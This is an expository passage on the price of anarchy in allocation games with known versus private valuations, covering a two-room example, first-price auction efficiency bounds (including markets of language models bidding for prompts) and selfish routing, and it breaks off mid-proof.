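# The price of anarchy in allocation games with known and with private valuations

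## What is compared: equilibria with known and with private valuations

The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when each member acts in her own interest. It is the ratio of the group's benefit in the best possible outcome to its benefit in the worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a situation in which no member gains by changing only her own behaviour. If the ratio is 1, the group loses nothing, and if it is 2, the group can lose half of the attainable benefit.

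Much of the research on this ratio concerns allocation games, in which the players' actions determine who gets which resources. Advertisers bid for slots on a search page, drivers choose routes, and users of a network bid for bandwidth. The simplest analyses assume complete information, which means that every player knows what every other player wants. Under incomplete information, each player knows her own wishes but has only a probability distribution over everyone else's. This change leaves the worst case the same in some games and makes it much worse in others. In *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (2014), Roughgarden proved that a ratio of 5/2 for a standard routing game still holds when drivers' destinations are private and independent of one another. For bandwidth divided in proportion to bids, Christodoulou, Sgouritsa and Tang showed in *On the Efficiency of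 the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) that the ratio can rise from 4/3 to at least √m/2, where m is the number of resources, so it has no upper limit.

### Two players and two rooms

We can introduce all the concepts with a small game. Ann and Ben each ask for one of two rooms, East or West, without seeing the other's request. If they ask for different rooms, both get what they asked for. If they ask for the same room, a fair coin decides who gets it, the loser gets nothing, and the other room stays empty.

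A player's type, or valuation, is what she privately knows about herself, which here is how much she values each room. Suppose for now that there are only three types. An east-only player values East at 1 and West at 0, a west-only player has the opposite values, and a flexible player values either room at 1. In general, $t_i$ is the type of player $i$, $a_i$ is her action, and $u_i(t_i;a)$ is her payoff when the players choose the actions $a$. In other games, the type may also limit which actions are available. For example, a driver's origin and destination determine which paths she can use.

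Social welfare, $W(t;a)$, is the sum of the players' values for what they receive. In an auction, each bidder's payoff is her value minus her payment, but welfare excludes payments because the seller gains what the bidders pay. The rooms are free, so here welfare equals the players' total payoff.

When types are known, every pure Nash equilibrium of this game is optimal. A pure Nash equilibrium is a choice of one fixed action per player from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Suppose both players are flexible and each knows that the other is. Ann asking for East and Ben for West is then an equilibrium, with welfare 2. Both asking for East is not, since either could ask for West instead and be certain of a room. An east-only player always asks for East, and a flexible player who knows this asks for West. If both players are east-only, both ask for East, which is still optimal because only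 one of them could have the room.

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, each player may randomise independently of the others. If Ann and Ben are both flexible and each tosses a private coin to pick a room, neither can do better, because the other is equally likely to pick either room. They clash half the time, and expected welfare falls to 3/2. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) describes an auction in which two bidders each pick one of two items at random and bid a random amount on it. Each item finds a buyer with probability 3/4, so expected welfare is again 3/2 out of a possible 2.

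Players can also coordinate their randomness. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution generates all the actions, and no player would rather commit in advance to one fixed action. A correlated equilibrium is stricter in that no player wants to deviate even after learning which action the distribution has picked for her. Players reach coarse correlated equilibria in the long run if they learn from repeated play without regret, that is, if in hindsight no fixed action would have served them noticeably better on average. A public coin that sends Ann East and Ben West, or the reverse, gives welfare 2. Every coarse correlated equilibrium between two flexible players gives at least 3/2. Ben asks for one of the rooms at most half the time, so Ann could expect at least 3/4 by always asking for that room, and the same holds for Ben.

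Now let types be private. Before play, a chance move draws the types from a distribution $F$ that everybody knows, the prior, and each player sees only her own. The prior is independent if one player's type tells nothing about another's, and otherwise it is correlated. A strategy $\sigma_i$ is a rule that assigns to each type of player $i$ an action, possibly a random one. The strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$, every type $t_i$ and every alternative action $a_i'$,

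$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(t_i;a)\,\big|\,t_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[u_i(t_i;a_i',a_{-i})\,\big|\,t_i\big],$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of the other players and the expectation runs over their types and over any randomness in the strategies. Suppose Ann is certainly flexible, while Ben is east-only or west-only with equal probability. Ben asks for the room he wants. Ann cannot tell which one that is, so either request is a best response for her, and expected welfare is 3/2.

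### The two ratios and their order

Write $\mathrm{OPT}(t)$ for the highest welfare possible when the types are $t$. The pure price of anarchy takes the worst case over valuations and over pure Nash equilibria (PNE):

$$\text{Pure price of anarchy}\;=\;\max_{t}\;\max_{a\,\in\,\mathrm{PNE}(t)}\;\frac{\mathrm{OPT}(t)}{W(t;a)}.$$

The Bayesian price of anarchy takes the worst case over priors and over Bayes-Nash equilibria (BNE):

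$$\text{Bayesian price of anarchy}\;=\;\max_{F}\;\max_{\sigma\,\in\,\mathrm{BNE}(F)}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{t\sim F}\,\mathrm{OPT}(t)}{\mathbb{E}_{t\sim F}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma(t)}\,W(t;a)}.$$

Unless stated otherwise, $F$ ranges only over independent priors. The ratio is optimal welfare divided by equilibrium welfare, as in *Bayesian Games and the Smoothness Framework* (Syrgkanis, 2012), so it is at least 1 and a larger ratio means a larger loss. Other authors, including Roughgarden, use the inverse for welfare, so their 1/2 corresponds to 2 here. When players minimise costs such as delay, the ratio is equilibrium cost divided by optimal cost.

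The Bayesian figure is never smaller than the pure one. Take any type profile $t^*$ and any pure equilibrium $a$ at $t^*$, and let the prior put probability 1 on $t^*$. Such a prior is independent, trivially, because nobody's type is uncertain. Each player is sure of the others' types, so the condition for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium becomes the ordinary condition that no player gains by leaving $a$ alone. Both expectations reduce to single numbers, and the ratio $\mathrm{OPT}(t^*)/W(t^*;a)$ turns up among those over which the Bayesian maximum ranges. The same argument covers mixed equilibria. Allowing correlated priors as well only lengthens the list of candidates for the maximum, so

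$$\text{pure}\;\le\;\text{mixed}\;\le\;\text{Bayesian, independent}\;\le\;\text{Bayesian, correlated}.$$

Syrgkanis points out that every example of a bad equilibrium with known types is therefore also an example with private types. If a matching upper bound carries over to private types, the price of anarchy is the same in both settings.

### Randomness, privacy and correlation

Comparing pure with Bayesian equilibria mixes the effect of randomised actions with the effect of private types. In the room game, the pure price of anarchy is 1. Allowing randomised actions raises it to 4/3, the ratio of 2 to 3/2, even though both players still know exactly what the other wants. The price of anarchy is also 4/3 when types are private and Ann cannot tell which room Ben needs, although neither player randomises in that case.

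Randomness and independent private types together do no further harm in this game. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that Ann and Ben ask for East. If their types are independent, they clash with probability

$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)\;=\;\tfrac12+2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

The probability of a clash exceeds one half only if both players are more likely to request the same room, say East. Either player, when flexible, then strictly prefers West, so only east-only players request East. When two of them meet, even the optimal allocation leaves a room unused. The avoidable loss is therefore at most $(1-p)(1-q)$, which is below 1/4, and welfare is at least 1, so the ratio is below 5/4. In every other case the players clash at most half the time, so welfare is at least 3/2 and the ratio is at most 4/3.

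This limit can fail when types are correlated. Suppose three type profiles are equally likely: Ann is flexible and Ben is east-only, both are flexible, or Ann is west-only and Ben is flexible. Suppose also that a flexible Ann asks for East and a flexible Ben asks for West. A flexible Ann then thinks Ben is equally likely to be east-only and ask for East or to be flexible and ask for West, so she has no reason to switch. By symmetry, neither does a flexible Ben. They make the same request in two of the three profiles, so expected welfare is 4/3. The optimum is 2, so the ratio is 3/2.

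Each step changes what a player knows when she considers a deviation. With known types and pure actions, Ann knows exactly where Ben will be and can avoid him. If he randomises, she knows his wishes but not his request. With private types she knows neither, though under an independent prior her beliefs about Ben are the same whatever her own type. Under a correlated prior her own type is also evidence about his, and Roughgarden shows that general guarantees which hold for independent types can fail when types are correlated.

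The size of the gap also depends on which valuations the game allows. Suppose the players can attach any non-negative values to the rooms. A player who asks for her favourite room secures at least half of its value to her, whatever the other does. So in every equilibrium, with known or private types and with any prior, total payoff is at least half the optimum. It can be exactly half even with known types. If Ann values only East, and Ben values neither room but asks for East anyway because he has nothing to gain elsewhere, welfare is 1/2 instead of 1. With this wider set of valuations, all four figures are therefore exactly 2, and the worst case with known types is as bad as the worst case with private types.

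### Hiding types in a fixed game

Each figure is a maximum over a different set of situations, so the ordering does not show that players do worse when they know less. To measure the effect of secrecy in a particular game, one has to hold the prior fixed and compare the equilibria under private types with the average over equilibria under known types. Alon, Emek and colleagues (2010), in *Bayesian Ignorance*, made this comparison for games of sharing network costs and found effects in both directions, including cases where "ignorance is bliss".

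In the room game, too, revealing types can raise or lower welfare. When Ben is east-only or west-only with equal probability, telling Ann his type raises welfare from 3/2 to 2. Now suppose Ann is always flexible, while Ben is east-only with probability 3/5 and flexible with probability 2/5. If types are private, Ben asks for East with probability at least 3/5, so Ann asks for West, and a flexible Ben therefore prefers East. This is the only equilibrium, and they never clash, so welfare is 2. If types are known, they can play the coin-tossing equilibrium whenever Ben is flexible, and worst-case welfare averages 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 3/2 = 9/5. Keeping types private raises worst-case welfare here because Ann's uncertainty removes the coin-tossing equilibrium.

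### An optimum with full knowledge

The numerator of the Bayesian ratio is based on $\mathrm{OPT}(t)$, the best allocation for everyone's realised types, while each player acts on her own type alone. *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information* (2015) describes the same benchmark as the work of a central coordinator who observes all the types. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from missing information rather than selfishness. For example, if Ann can use either room and Ben is equally likely to need either one, even a planner who wrote both players' strategies in advance could not achieve an expected welfare above 3/2, because Ann's instruction cannot depend on which room Ben needs.

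Fujii (2025), in *The power of mediators*, calls the loss that remains under such a planner the strategy representability gap. The planner's best result splits the Bayesian ratio into two factors. The first is the full-knowledge optimum divided by the planner's best result, which measures the loss from dispersed information. The second is the planner's best result divided by equilibrium welfare, which measures the loss from strategic behaviour. In the example just given, the factors are 4/3 and 1. In the correlated example, they are 1 and 3/2, because a planner could prevent every clash by sending a flexible Ann West and a flexible Ben East. That plan is also an equilibrium, so the players could have avoided the entire loss without extra information.

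The Bayesian ratio also divides one expectation by another rather than averaging the ratio over type profiles. In the correlated example, the three profiles have ratios 2, 1 and 2, which average 5/3, but the Bayesian ratio is 3/2. Dividing expectations gives less weight to profiles in which little welfare is at stake.

### How the two settings came together

Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, complained that game theorists had confined themselves almost entirely to complete information. He blamed an infinite regress of beliefs. A firm setting its price against a rival with unknown costs needs a belief about those costs, then a belief about what the rival believes about the firm's costs, and so on. Harsanyi avoided the regress by imagining a lottery that draws all the players' types from a commonly known distribution, the prior of the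 Bayesian game, and shows each player only her own type.

The inefficiency ratio was introduced three decades later, for games without the lottery. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) studied users who send traffic over parallel links, and assumed that each user knows the situation of all the others. They allowed users to randomize their actions. In their first lower bound, two users with one unit of traffic each choose between two links by a fair coin, so the expected load on the busier link is 3/2, although 1 is possible. They called the inefficiency ratio the "coordination ratio"; the name "price of anarchy" appears in the abstract of the journal version (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009).

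Later authors often began with pure equilibria because, as Roughgarden explains, they are easier to analyse when there are no probability distributions to handle. He also explains why the analysis should go beyond them: some games have no pure equilibrium, in others finding one is computationally intractable, and natural ways of learning may never arrive at one.

A further objection for auctions is that bidders do not know each other's valuations. Neither does the seller, who could otherwise give each item to whoever values it most without holding an auction. A bidder who pays what she bids has to bid below her value to gain anything. How far below depends on what she expects her rivals to bid, and their bids depend on valuations she does not know.

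## One item sold by first-price auction

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder gets the item and pays what she bid. Losers pay nothing. To profit from winning, bidders shade their bids, that is, they bid less than the item is worth to them. Welfare is the winner's value, and the optimum is the highest value among the bidders. An equilibrium therefore loses welfare only when someone with a lower value wins.

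If the bidders know each other's values, every Nash equilibrium, even a mixed one, achieves the optimum, so the price of anarchy is 1. With independent private values, the price of anarchy rises to e²/(e²−1), about 1.157, so the worst equilibrium achieves about 86.5 percent of the optimum. With correlated values, it is e/(e−1), about 1.582, and the worst equilibrium achieves about 63 percent.

### When bidders know each other's values

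Suppose Ann values the item at 2 and Ben at 1, and both know it. In a pure equilibrium they bid the same price, between 1 and 2, and Ann wins the tie. At a price below 1 the loser would outbid the winner, and at a price above 2 the winner would lose money. If the auction breaks ties in Ben's favour, no exact pure equilibrium exists, but Ann can bid slightly more than Ben, which gives an equilibrium up to an arbitrarily small error.

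Randomised actions raised the ratio from 1 to 4/3 in the room game of the previous section, but they do not raise it here. Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), in *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, proved that the highest-value bidder wins in every correlated equilibrium, and therefore in every mixed equilibrium. They first show that the winning bid is never below $v_2$, where $v_1\ge v_2$ are the two highest values.

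Suppose that winning bids reach down to some level $p^*<v_2$. Let $p$ be a price slightly above $p^*$, and let $\delta$ be the probability that the winning bid is below $p$. The two highest-value bidders cannot both win more than half of these cases, so one of them wins with a bid below $p$ with probability at most $\delta/2$. If she replaced every bid of $p$ or less with a bid just above $p$, her probability of winning would rise by at least $\delta/2$, and each extra win would earn her at least almost $v_2-p$. In the cases she already won, she would pay at most about $p-p^*$ more. The change raises her expected profit if $p$ is close enough to $p^*$, so the original bids were not an equilibrium.

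It follows that nobody with a value below $v_1$ wins. Such a bidder has a value of at most $v_2$ and would have to pay at least $v_2$, so she avoids a loss only if both equal $v_2$. But then the top bidder would replace her own bids of $v_2$ or less with a bid just above $v_2$, which costs her almost nothing and wins the cases she would otherwise lose to that bidder, at a profit of almost $v_1-v_2$.

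The first step relies on a bidder raising her bid only when it would have been low. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, she can only consider switching to one fixed bid, so the outcome can be inefficient. In an example by Feldman and colleagues, Ann again has value 2 and Ben value 1. A joint distribution picks one of the prices 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, with probabilities of 2, 2, 3, 11, 19 and 63 percent, and both bid almost exactly that price. Ben wins at the two lowest prices and Ann at the others. Ann earns 1.016 on average, more than the 1 she would earn from a fixed bid of 1, which would always win. Average welfare is 1.96, below the maximum of 2.

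*Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets* (2026) credits Syrgkanis with a worse example, in which the ratio reaches e/(e−1) for a single item. The example requires a player who sometimes bids above his own value. Feldman and colleagues showed that if no player does this, the equilibrium keeps at least 81.4 percent of the optimal welfare, and this bound cannot be improved. Bidders who learn from repeated play can therefore lose welfare even if they know each other's values.

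### Equal and unequal bidders with private values

Now Ann and Ben draw their values independently from the uniform distribution on [0,1], and each sees only their own. If Ben bids half his value, his bids are uniform on [0,1/2], so Ann wins with probability $2b$ when she bids $b$. With value $v$ she earns $2b(v-b)$ on average, which is highest at $b=v/2$. So she also bids half her value, and by symmetry this is an equilibrium, in which the bidder with the higher value always wins.

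With $n$ such bidders, as Roughgarden and colleagues explain, each bids the fraction $(n-1)/n$ of her value, so bidders shade less as $n$ grows. Whenever all bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution, the equilibrium is unique and efficient. Everyone follows the same increasing bidding rule, so the bids are in the same order as the values. Shading by itself only shifts money from the seller to the winner, but welfare suffers when bidders shade by different amounts.

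Vickrey (1961) gave an example with unequal bidders. A weak bidder has a value uniform on [0,1] and a strong bidder has a value uniform on [0,2]. Their equilibrium bids are

$$s_{\text{weak}}(v)=\frac{4}{3v}\left(1-\sqrt{1-\tfrac34v^2}\right),\qquad s_{\text{strong}}(v)=\frac{4}{3v}\left(\sqrt{1+\tfrac34v^2}-1\right).$$

Both bid between 0 and 2/3. At a value of 1, the weak bidder bids 0.67 and the strong bidder only 0.43. The strong bidder faces a rival who is often worth little, so he can afford to shade more. Setting the two bids equal shows that a weak bidder with value $v$ beats every strong bidder with a value up to $v/\sqrt{1-3v^2/4}$. For $v=0.8$ this limit is about 1.11, and for $v=1$ it is 2, so a weak bidder with value 1 always wins. The expected loss is

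$$\frac14\int_0^1 v^2\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-3v^2/4}}-1\right)^2dv\;\approx\;0.0205,$$

which is 1.9 percent of the expected optimum of 13/12.

### A certain value against an uncertain one

The loss can also appear when one number changes. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's value is 2, while Ben's is private and uniform on [0,1]. If Ben bids his value, a bid of $b$ up to 1 earns Ann $b(2-b)$ on average. This rises until $b=1$, so she bids 1 and always wins. If Ann's value is 1 instead, a bid of 1 earns her nothing, so she bids less and risks losing.

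Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, worked out an equilibrium for this second case and noted that none of its equilibria is pure or fully efficient. Ann cannot settle on a fixed bid below 1, since Ben would top it by a hair whenever his value was higher. She instead draws her bid from the interval [1/2, 3/4] so that

$$\Pr[\text{Ann's bid}\le b]=\frac{1}{4b-2}\exp\!\left(\frac{4b-3}{2b-1}\right).$$

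Ben bids $\max\{0,\,1-1/(4v)\}$ when his value is $v$. His bid is then at most $b$ with probability $1/(4-4b)$, so Ann's expected payoff is $(1-b)/(4-4b)=1/4$ from every bid between 0 and 3/4, and she is indifferent among them. She draws her bid from a distribution for which Ben's expected payoff, $(v-b)\Pr[\text{Ann's bid}\le b]$, is largest at the bid he makes.

Ben wins only if his value is above 1/2, and then with probability

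$$P(v)=\frac{v}{2v-1}\exp\!\left(-\frac{2(1-v)}{2v-1}\right).$$

| Ben's value | Ben's bid | Probability that he wins | Welfare lost if he wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.583 | 5% | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.643 | 39% | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.688 | 68% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.722 | 88% | 0.1 |

The optimum is always 1, because Ann's value is at least as high as Ben's. To find the expected loss, we average $(1-v)P(v)$ over Ben's values and substitute $u=2v-1$:

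$$\int_{1/2}^{1}(1-v)\,P(v)\,dv=\frac18\int_0^1\frac{1-u^2}{u}\,e^{\,1-1/u}\,du\;\approx\;0.0373.$$

The equilibrium therefore loses about 3.7 percent of the optimum, so the ratio of the optimum to the equilibrium value is 1.039. The same substitution shows that Ben wins exactly a quarter of the auctions and that his average value when he wins is about 0.85.

If Ann knew Ben's value, the loss would be zero for every draw. Mixed equilibria with known values are efficient, so her randomising alone cannot cause the loss. A good allocation is also possible even though the information is dispersed. A planner who wrote the bidding rules in advance could tell everyone to bid half her value, and the bidder with the highest value would always win. In the terms of the previous section, the whole loss therefore comes from strategic behaviour. Revealing the values never lowers equilibrium welfare here,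 whereas it could in the room game.

### A bound from bidding half one's value

Explicit equilibria are known for few first-price auctions. Vickrey left open the general case of two bidders with values drawn from different uniform distributions, and Kaplan and Zamir solved it only in 2012 (Hoy, Taggart and Wang, 2018, *An Improved Welfare Guarantee for First Price Auctions*). A bound on all equilibria must therefore be proved without solving for them.

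Roughgarden and colleagues prove a bound of 2 with a single hypothetical deviation: each bidder considers bidding half her value. Let $p(b)$ be the highest bid when the players bid $b=(b_1,\dots,b_n)$. Whatever the others do, bidder $i$ would then get

$$u_i\!\left(\tfrac{v_i}{2},b_{-i}\right)\;\ge\;\tfrac{v_i}{2}-p(b).$$

If the new bid wins, she earns $v_i/2$, which is at least the right-hand side. If it loses, she earns 0, but someone else has bid at least $v_i/2$, so the right-hand side is zero or negative. The new bid also never earns less than 0. We can therefore use the displayed inequality for the bidder with the highest value and 0 for everyone else, which gives

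$$\sum_i u_i\!\left(\tfrac{v_i}{2},b_{-i}\right)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OPT}(v)-p(b).$$

At equilibrium no bidder gains by this deviation, so the bidders' total expected payoff is at least the expectation of the right-hand side. Welfare is the total payoff plus the seller's revenue, $p(b)$. Adding the expected revenue to both sides therefore cancels the price on the right and shows that expected welfare is at least half the expected optimum.

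The argument works for private values because a bidder can bid half her value without knowing anything about the others, including whether her value is the highest. Values need not be independent, because the inequality holds for every combination of values and bids, and each bidder compares her equilibrium bid with the deviation using what she can infer about the others from her own value.

A randomised deviation improves the bound, as Syrgkanis and Tardos showed in *Composable and Efficient Mechanisms* (2013). A bidder with value $v$ draws a bid $x$ from the interval $[0,(1-1/e)v]$ with density $1/(v-x)$. If the highest competing bid is $q$, and $q$ lies in that interval, she expects

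$$\int_q^{(1-1/e)v}(v-x)\,\frac{1}{v-x}\,dx=\left(1-\tfrac1e\right)v-q.$$

A lower winning bid earns her more, but the density makes it proportionally less likely, so the two effects cancel. If $q$ lies above the interval, she earns 0, which is more than the right-hand side. The rest of the proof is the same with $1-1/e$ in place of 1/2, so the ratio falls from 2 to e/(e−1).

### Independent values

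Hartline, Hoy and Taggart (2014), in *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue*, derived the e/(e−1) bound in another way. Later authors also credit them with an auction with independent values whose equilibrium keeps 86.9 percent of the optimum. The worst case for independent values therefore lay between the 63.2 percent guaranteed by the bound and 86.9 percent. Hoy and colleagues raised the lower limit to 74.3 percent in 2018, and Jin and Lu proved in 2022 that the worst case is exactly 1−1/e², about 86.5 percent.

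Hoy and colleagues improved the bound by counting more of the value that goes to bidders who win an item that someone else values more. The older proofs count only what such a winner pays, but she also bids less than her value. In the example above, Ben bids 0.688 when his value is 0.8, and the older proofs leave out the difference. When valuations are independent, any two bidders face the same competition from everybody else. If Ben outbids Ann, each of them must prefer their own bid to the other's. Dividing these two conditions cancels the common competition and leaves a lower bound on Ben's value that is above his bid.

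The worst case that Jin and Lu found has the same shape as the 2014 example. Ann's value is 1, and she faces a very large number of small bidders with identical value distributions. Each small bidder hardly matters alone, but the highest of their bids is often substantial. Let $H(b)$ be the probability that Ann bids at most $b$ and $L(b)$ the probability that all the small bidders do. In the limit of infinitely many small bidders, the equilibrium follows these curves as a parameter $t$ runs from 1 to 2:

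$$b=1-t^2e^{2-2t},\qquad v=1-t\,e^{2-2t},\qquad H(b)=\frac{t^2}{4},\qquad L(b)=\frac{4/e^2}{1-b}.$$

Here $v$ is the value at which a small bidder bids $b$. Ann earns $(1-b)L(b)=4/e^2$, about 0.54, from any bid up to 1−4/e², about 0.46. She is therefore willing to randomise over the whole range, and she bids 0 a quarter of the time. A small bidder with the highest possible value, about 0.73, bids only 0.46. When a small bidder wins, the loss is $1-v$, so the expected loss is

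$$\int(1-v)\,H(b)\,L'(b)\,db=\frac{4}{e^2}\int_1^2\frac{t-1}{2}\,dt=\frac{1}{e^2}.$$

Small bidders win about 33 percent of the time, with an average value of about 0.59.

To show that nothing worse exists, Jin and Lu searched over bid distributions instead of values and strategies. One set of value distributions can have many equilibria, most of them without a formula. In the other direction the step is easy. If values are independent, so are the bids, and a bid of $b$ by player $i$ wins with probability $\prod_{k\ne i}B_k(b)$, where $B_k$ is the distribution of player $k$'s bids. Maximising $(v-b)\prod_{k\ne i}B_k(b)$ shows that a player who bids $b$ must have the value

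$$\varphi_i(b)=b+\left(\sum_{k\ne i}\frac{B_k'(b)}{B_k(b)}\right)^{-1}.$$

Ben's bids in the earlier example have the distribution $1/(4-4b)$, so $B'/B=1/(1-b)$. The formula correctly gives Ann the value $b+(1-b)=1$ at every bid. Any bid distributions for which the formula gives values that rise with the bid describe exactly one equilibrium, though the lowest bid needs special treatment.

Jin and Lu then change an arbitrary equilibrium step by step without improving its ratio. They rearrange the value curves so that the same bidder has the highest value at every bid. They flatten that bidder's curve, one jump at a time, until her value is constant. They replace all her rivals with many small bidders. This leaves only the distribution of her own bids to choose, and the calculus of variations yields the curve $H$ above.

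### Correlated values

The bound of e/(e−1) is exact when values are correlated. Syrgkanis gave an instance with three bidders, which Jin and Lu describe in *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022). Ann's value is 1. Her two rivals share a random value, which is at most $v$ with probability $1/(e(1-v))$ for $v$ between 0 and $1-1/e$, so it is 0 with probability $1/e$.

Each rival knows that the other has the same value, so both bid all of it. A lower bid would lose to the other rival, and a higher one would risk winning at a loss. Ann earns $(1-b)/(e(1-b))=1/e$ from every bid up to $1-1/e$. Bidding 0 is therefore a best response, and if ties at 0 go to her, she wins only when her rivals' value is 0. Expected welfare is

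$$\frac1e\cdot1+\left(1-\frac2e\right)=1-\frac1e,$$

where the second term is the rivals' expected value.

Ann's value is certain, so only her rivals' values are correlated. This correlation stops the rivals from shading their bids below their values. In the independent worst case, a small bidder can hope that the others have low values, so she bids well below her own. When she wins wrongly, less welfare is therefore lost than if her value were only as high as her bid. In the correlated instance, a rival who wins wrongly pays her full value, so the older accounting, which credits her with only her payment, is exact. The rivals win 63 percent of the time, and their average value when they win is only 0.42.

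The table gives the price of anarchy for each kind of equilibrium and, in brackets, the share of the optimum that the worst equilibrium achieves. With private values, the bids in a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium can depend jointly on everyone's values, as if a mediator saw all the values and recommended a bid to each player.

| Equilibrium | Known values | Independent private values | Correlated private values |
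|---|---|---|---|
| Nash or Bayes-Nash | 1 (100%) | 1.157 (86.5%) | 1.582 (63.2%) |
| Correlated | 1 (100%) | between 1.157 and 1.582; open in 2022 | 1.582 (63.2%) |
| Coarse correlated | 1.582 (63.2%) | 1.582 (63.2%) | 1.582 (63.2%) |
| Coarse correlated, no bid above value | 1.229 (81.4%) | between 1.229 and 1.582; open in 2022 | 1.582 (63.2%) |

Private values make a difference in the first row but not in the third, where coarse correlated equilibria already reach the worst figure with known values. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) treats the single-item Bayesian auction as settled. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) review the known bounds in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* and mention no advance on the two open ranges.

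### The best equilibrium

The worst equilibrium could overstate the problem if bidders usually settled on a better one. The correlated instance has a better equilibrium, in which Ann always bids $1-1/e$. This bid also earns her $1/e$, and she always wins, so no welfare is lost. The price of stability is the worst case across auctions when each auction is judged by its best equilibrium instead of its worst.

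Jin and Lu proved that for Bayes-Nash equilibria the price of stability equals the price of anarchy, both for independent and for correlated values. They change the correlated instance slightly, so that Ann has value 0 with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and her rivals' common value is at most $v$ with probability $(\varepsilon+1/e)/(\varepsilon+1-v)$. When Ann's value is 1, her payoff from a bid $b$ is proportional to $(1-b)/(1+\varepsilon-b)$, which falls as $b$ rises, so 0 is her only best bid. The rivals cannot agree to both bid less either. Ann sometimes has value 0 and bids 0, so if one rival lowered his bid, the other could outbid him at a profit. The bad equilibrium is therefore the only one, and its welfare approaches $1-1/e$ of the optimum as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. A similar change to the independent worst case leaves only the equilibrium that keeps $1-1/e^2$ of the optimal welfare.

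A mediator who knew all the values could tell the highest-value bidder to bid the second-highest value and every other bidder to bid just below her own value. Following this advice is an equilibrium up to an arbitrarily small error, and it is efficient. But the mediator would need to know the values, which the bidders keep private.

### Auctions between the extremes

In both worst cases, Ann's rivals often have values close to 0. Trivedi and colleagues showed how the bound improves if she always has a serious competitor. They had in mind markets in which AI models bid for the right to answer a user's prompt, each with a value equal to its expected reward minus its running cost. Suppose that at least two bidders always have values of at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the expected optimum. Competition between them keeps the winning bid, and so the winner's value, at that level or above. The general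 bound then applies only to the part of the optimum above it, and equilibrium keeps at least

$$\alpha+\left(1-\frac1e\right)(1-\alpha)=1-\frac1e+\frac{\alpha}{e}.$$

For $\alpha=1/2$ this guarantee is about 82 percent, even if values are correlated. It weakens quickly if the second competitor is sometimes missing. If two bidders reach 90 percent of the expected optimum in only nine auctions out of ten, the guarantee falls back to about 63 percent. With four such bidders, it is about 74 percent.

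They also showed that slight correlation weakens the bound for independent values only slightly. For a fixed number of bidders with bounded values, equilibrium welfare is at least $1-1/e^2$ of the optimum minus an error that vanishes as the joint distribution approaches an independent one, though the theorem gives no rate. The values need only be nearly independent conditional on public information, such as the text of the prompt. A hard prompt lowers every model's value, but the resulting correlation does not weaken the bound if all the bidders can see that the prompt is hard.

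Trivedi and colleagues simulated auctions among 110 language models, estimating values from the models' benchmark results and sizes. The approximate equilibria they computed achieved 99.2 percent of the optimum, or 98.8 percent when they steered the computation towards bad equilibria. The steered equilibrium lost more, 5.1 percent, in a small market with one strong general model and three weak or specialised ones, which resembles Jin and Lu's worst case. It lost 0.8 percent in a market of the same size and almost the same optimum, but with two strong models and two weak ones.

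## Routing traffic when destinations are private

In a first-price auction with independent values, hiding the values raises the price of anarchy from 1 to 1.157. In a standard model of road traffic, hiding the drivers' destinations doesn't change the price of anarchy. Total travel time in the worst equilibrium is 5/2 times the optimum in both settings. The proof also gives a general method for extending bounds from known to private types, but it works only if the players' types are independent. When drivers' destinations are correlated, the ratio can grow without limit.

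### A network of selfish drivers

The network consists of one-way links. Each of $n$ players sends one unit of traffic from her origin to her destination along a single path, which is why researchers call the model unsplittable routing. If $f_e$ players use link $e$, each of them incurs a delay of $\ell_e(f_e)=\alpha_ef_e+\beta_e$ there, where $\alpha_e$ and $\beta_e$ are non-negative constants. Delay functions of this form are called affine. A player's cost is the sum of the delays on her path, and the total cost is

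$$C=\sum_e f_e\,\ell_e(f_e).$$

In 2005, Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, and separately Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, found that the price of anarchy is exactly 5/2 when all players know each other's origins and destinations.

Four drivers and three towns are enough to reach this ratio. The roads U→V, U→W, V→W and W→V each have a delay equal to the number of drivers on them, and the roads V→U and W→U have no delay. Suppose that all four drivers take a detour:

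| Driver | Trip | Route taken | Her delay | Her delay if she alone drove directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | U to V | U→W→V | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Ben | U to W | U→V→W | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Cara | V to W | V→U→W | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Dan | W to V | W→U→V | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |

No driver gains by switching routes alone, so this is an equilibrium, and its total cost is 10. If all four drove directly, each would have a road to herself and the total cost would be 4.

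Roughgarden introduced a version in which each player's origin and destination are her private type. The network and the delay functions are public.

### Why the ratio is at most 5/2

Start with known types. Let $P_1,\dots,P_n$ be the players' paths in an equilibrium and $P_1^*,\dots,P_n^*$ their paths in an optimal routing, and let $f_e$ and $f_e^*$ be the numbers of players on link $e$ in each. Every player considers one hypothetical deviation: she switches to her own path in the optimum while the others stay where they are. At equilibrium this cannot lower her cost, so

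$$C(P)=\sum_i c_i(P)\;\le\;\sum_i c_i(P_i^*,P_{-i})\;\le\;\sum_e f_e^*\,\ell_e(f_e+1).$$

The last step holds because a player who switches shares link $e$ with at most $f_e$ others, and $f_e^*$ players have that link on their optimal path.

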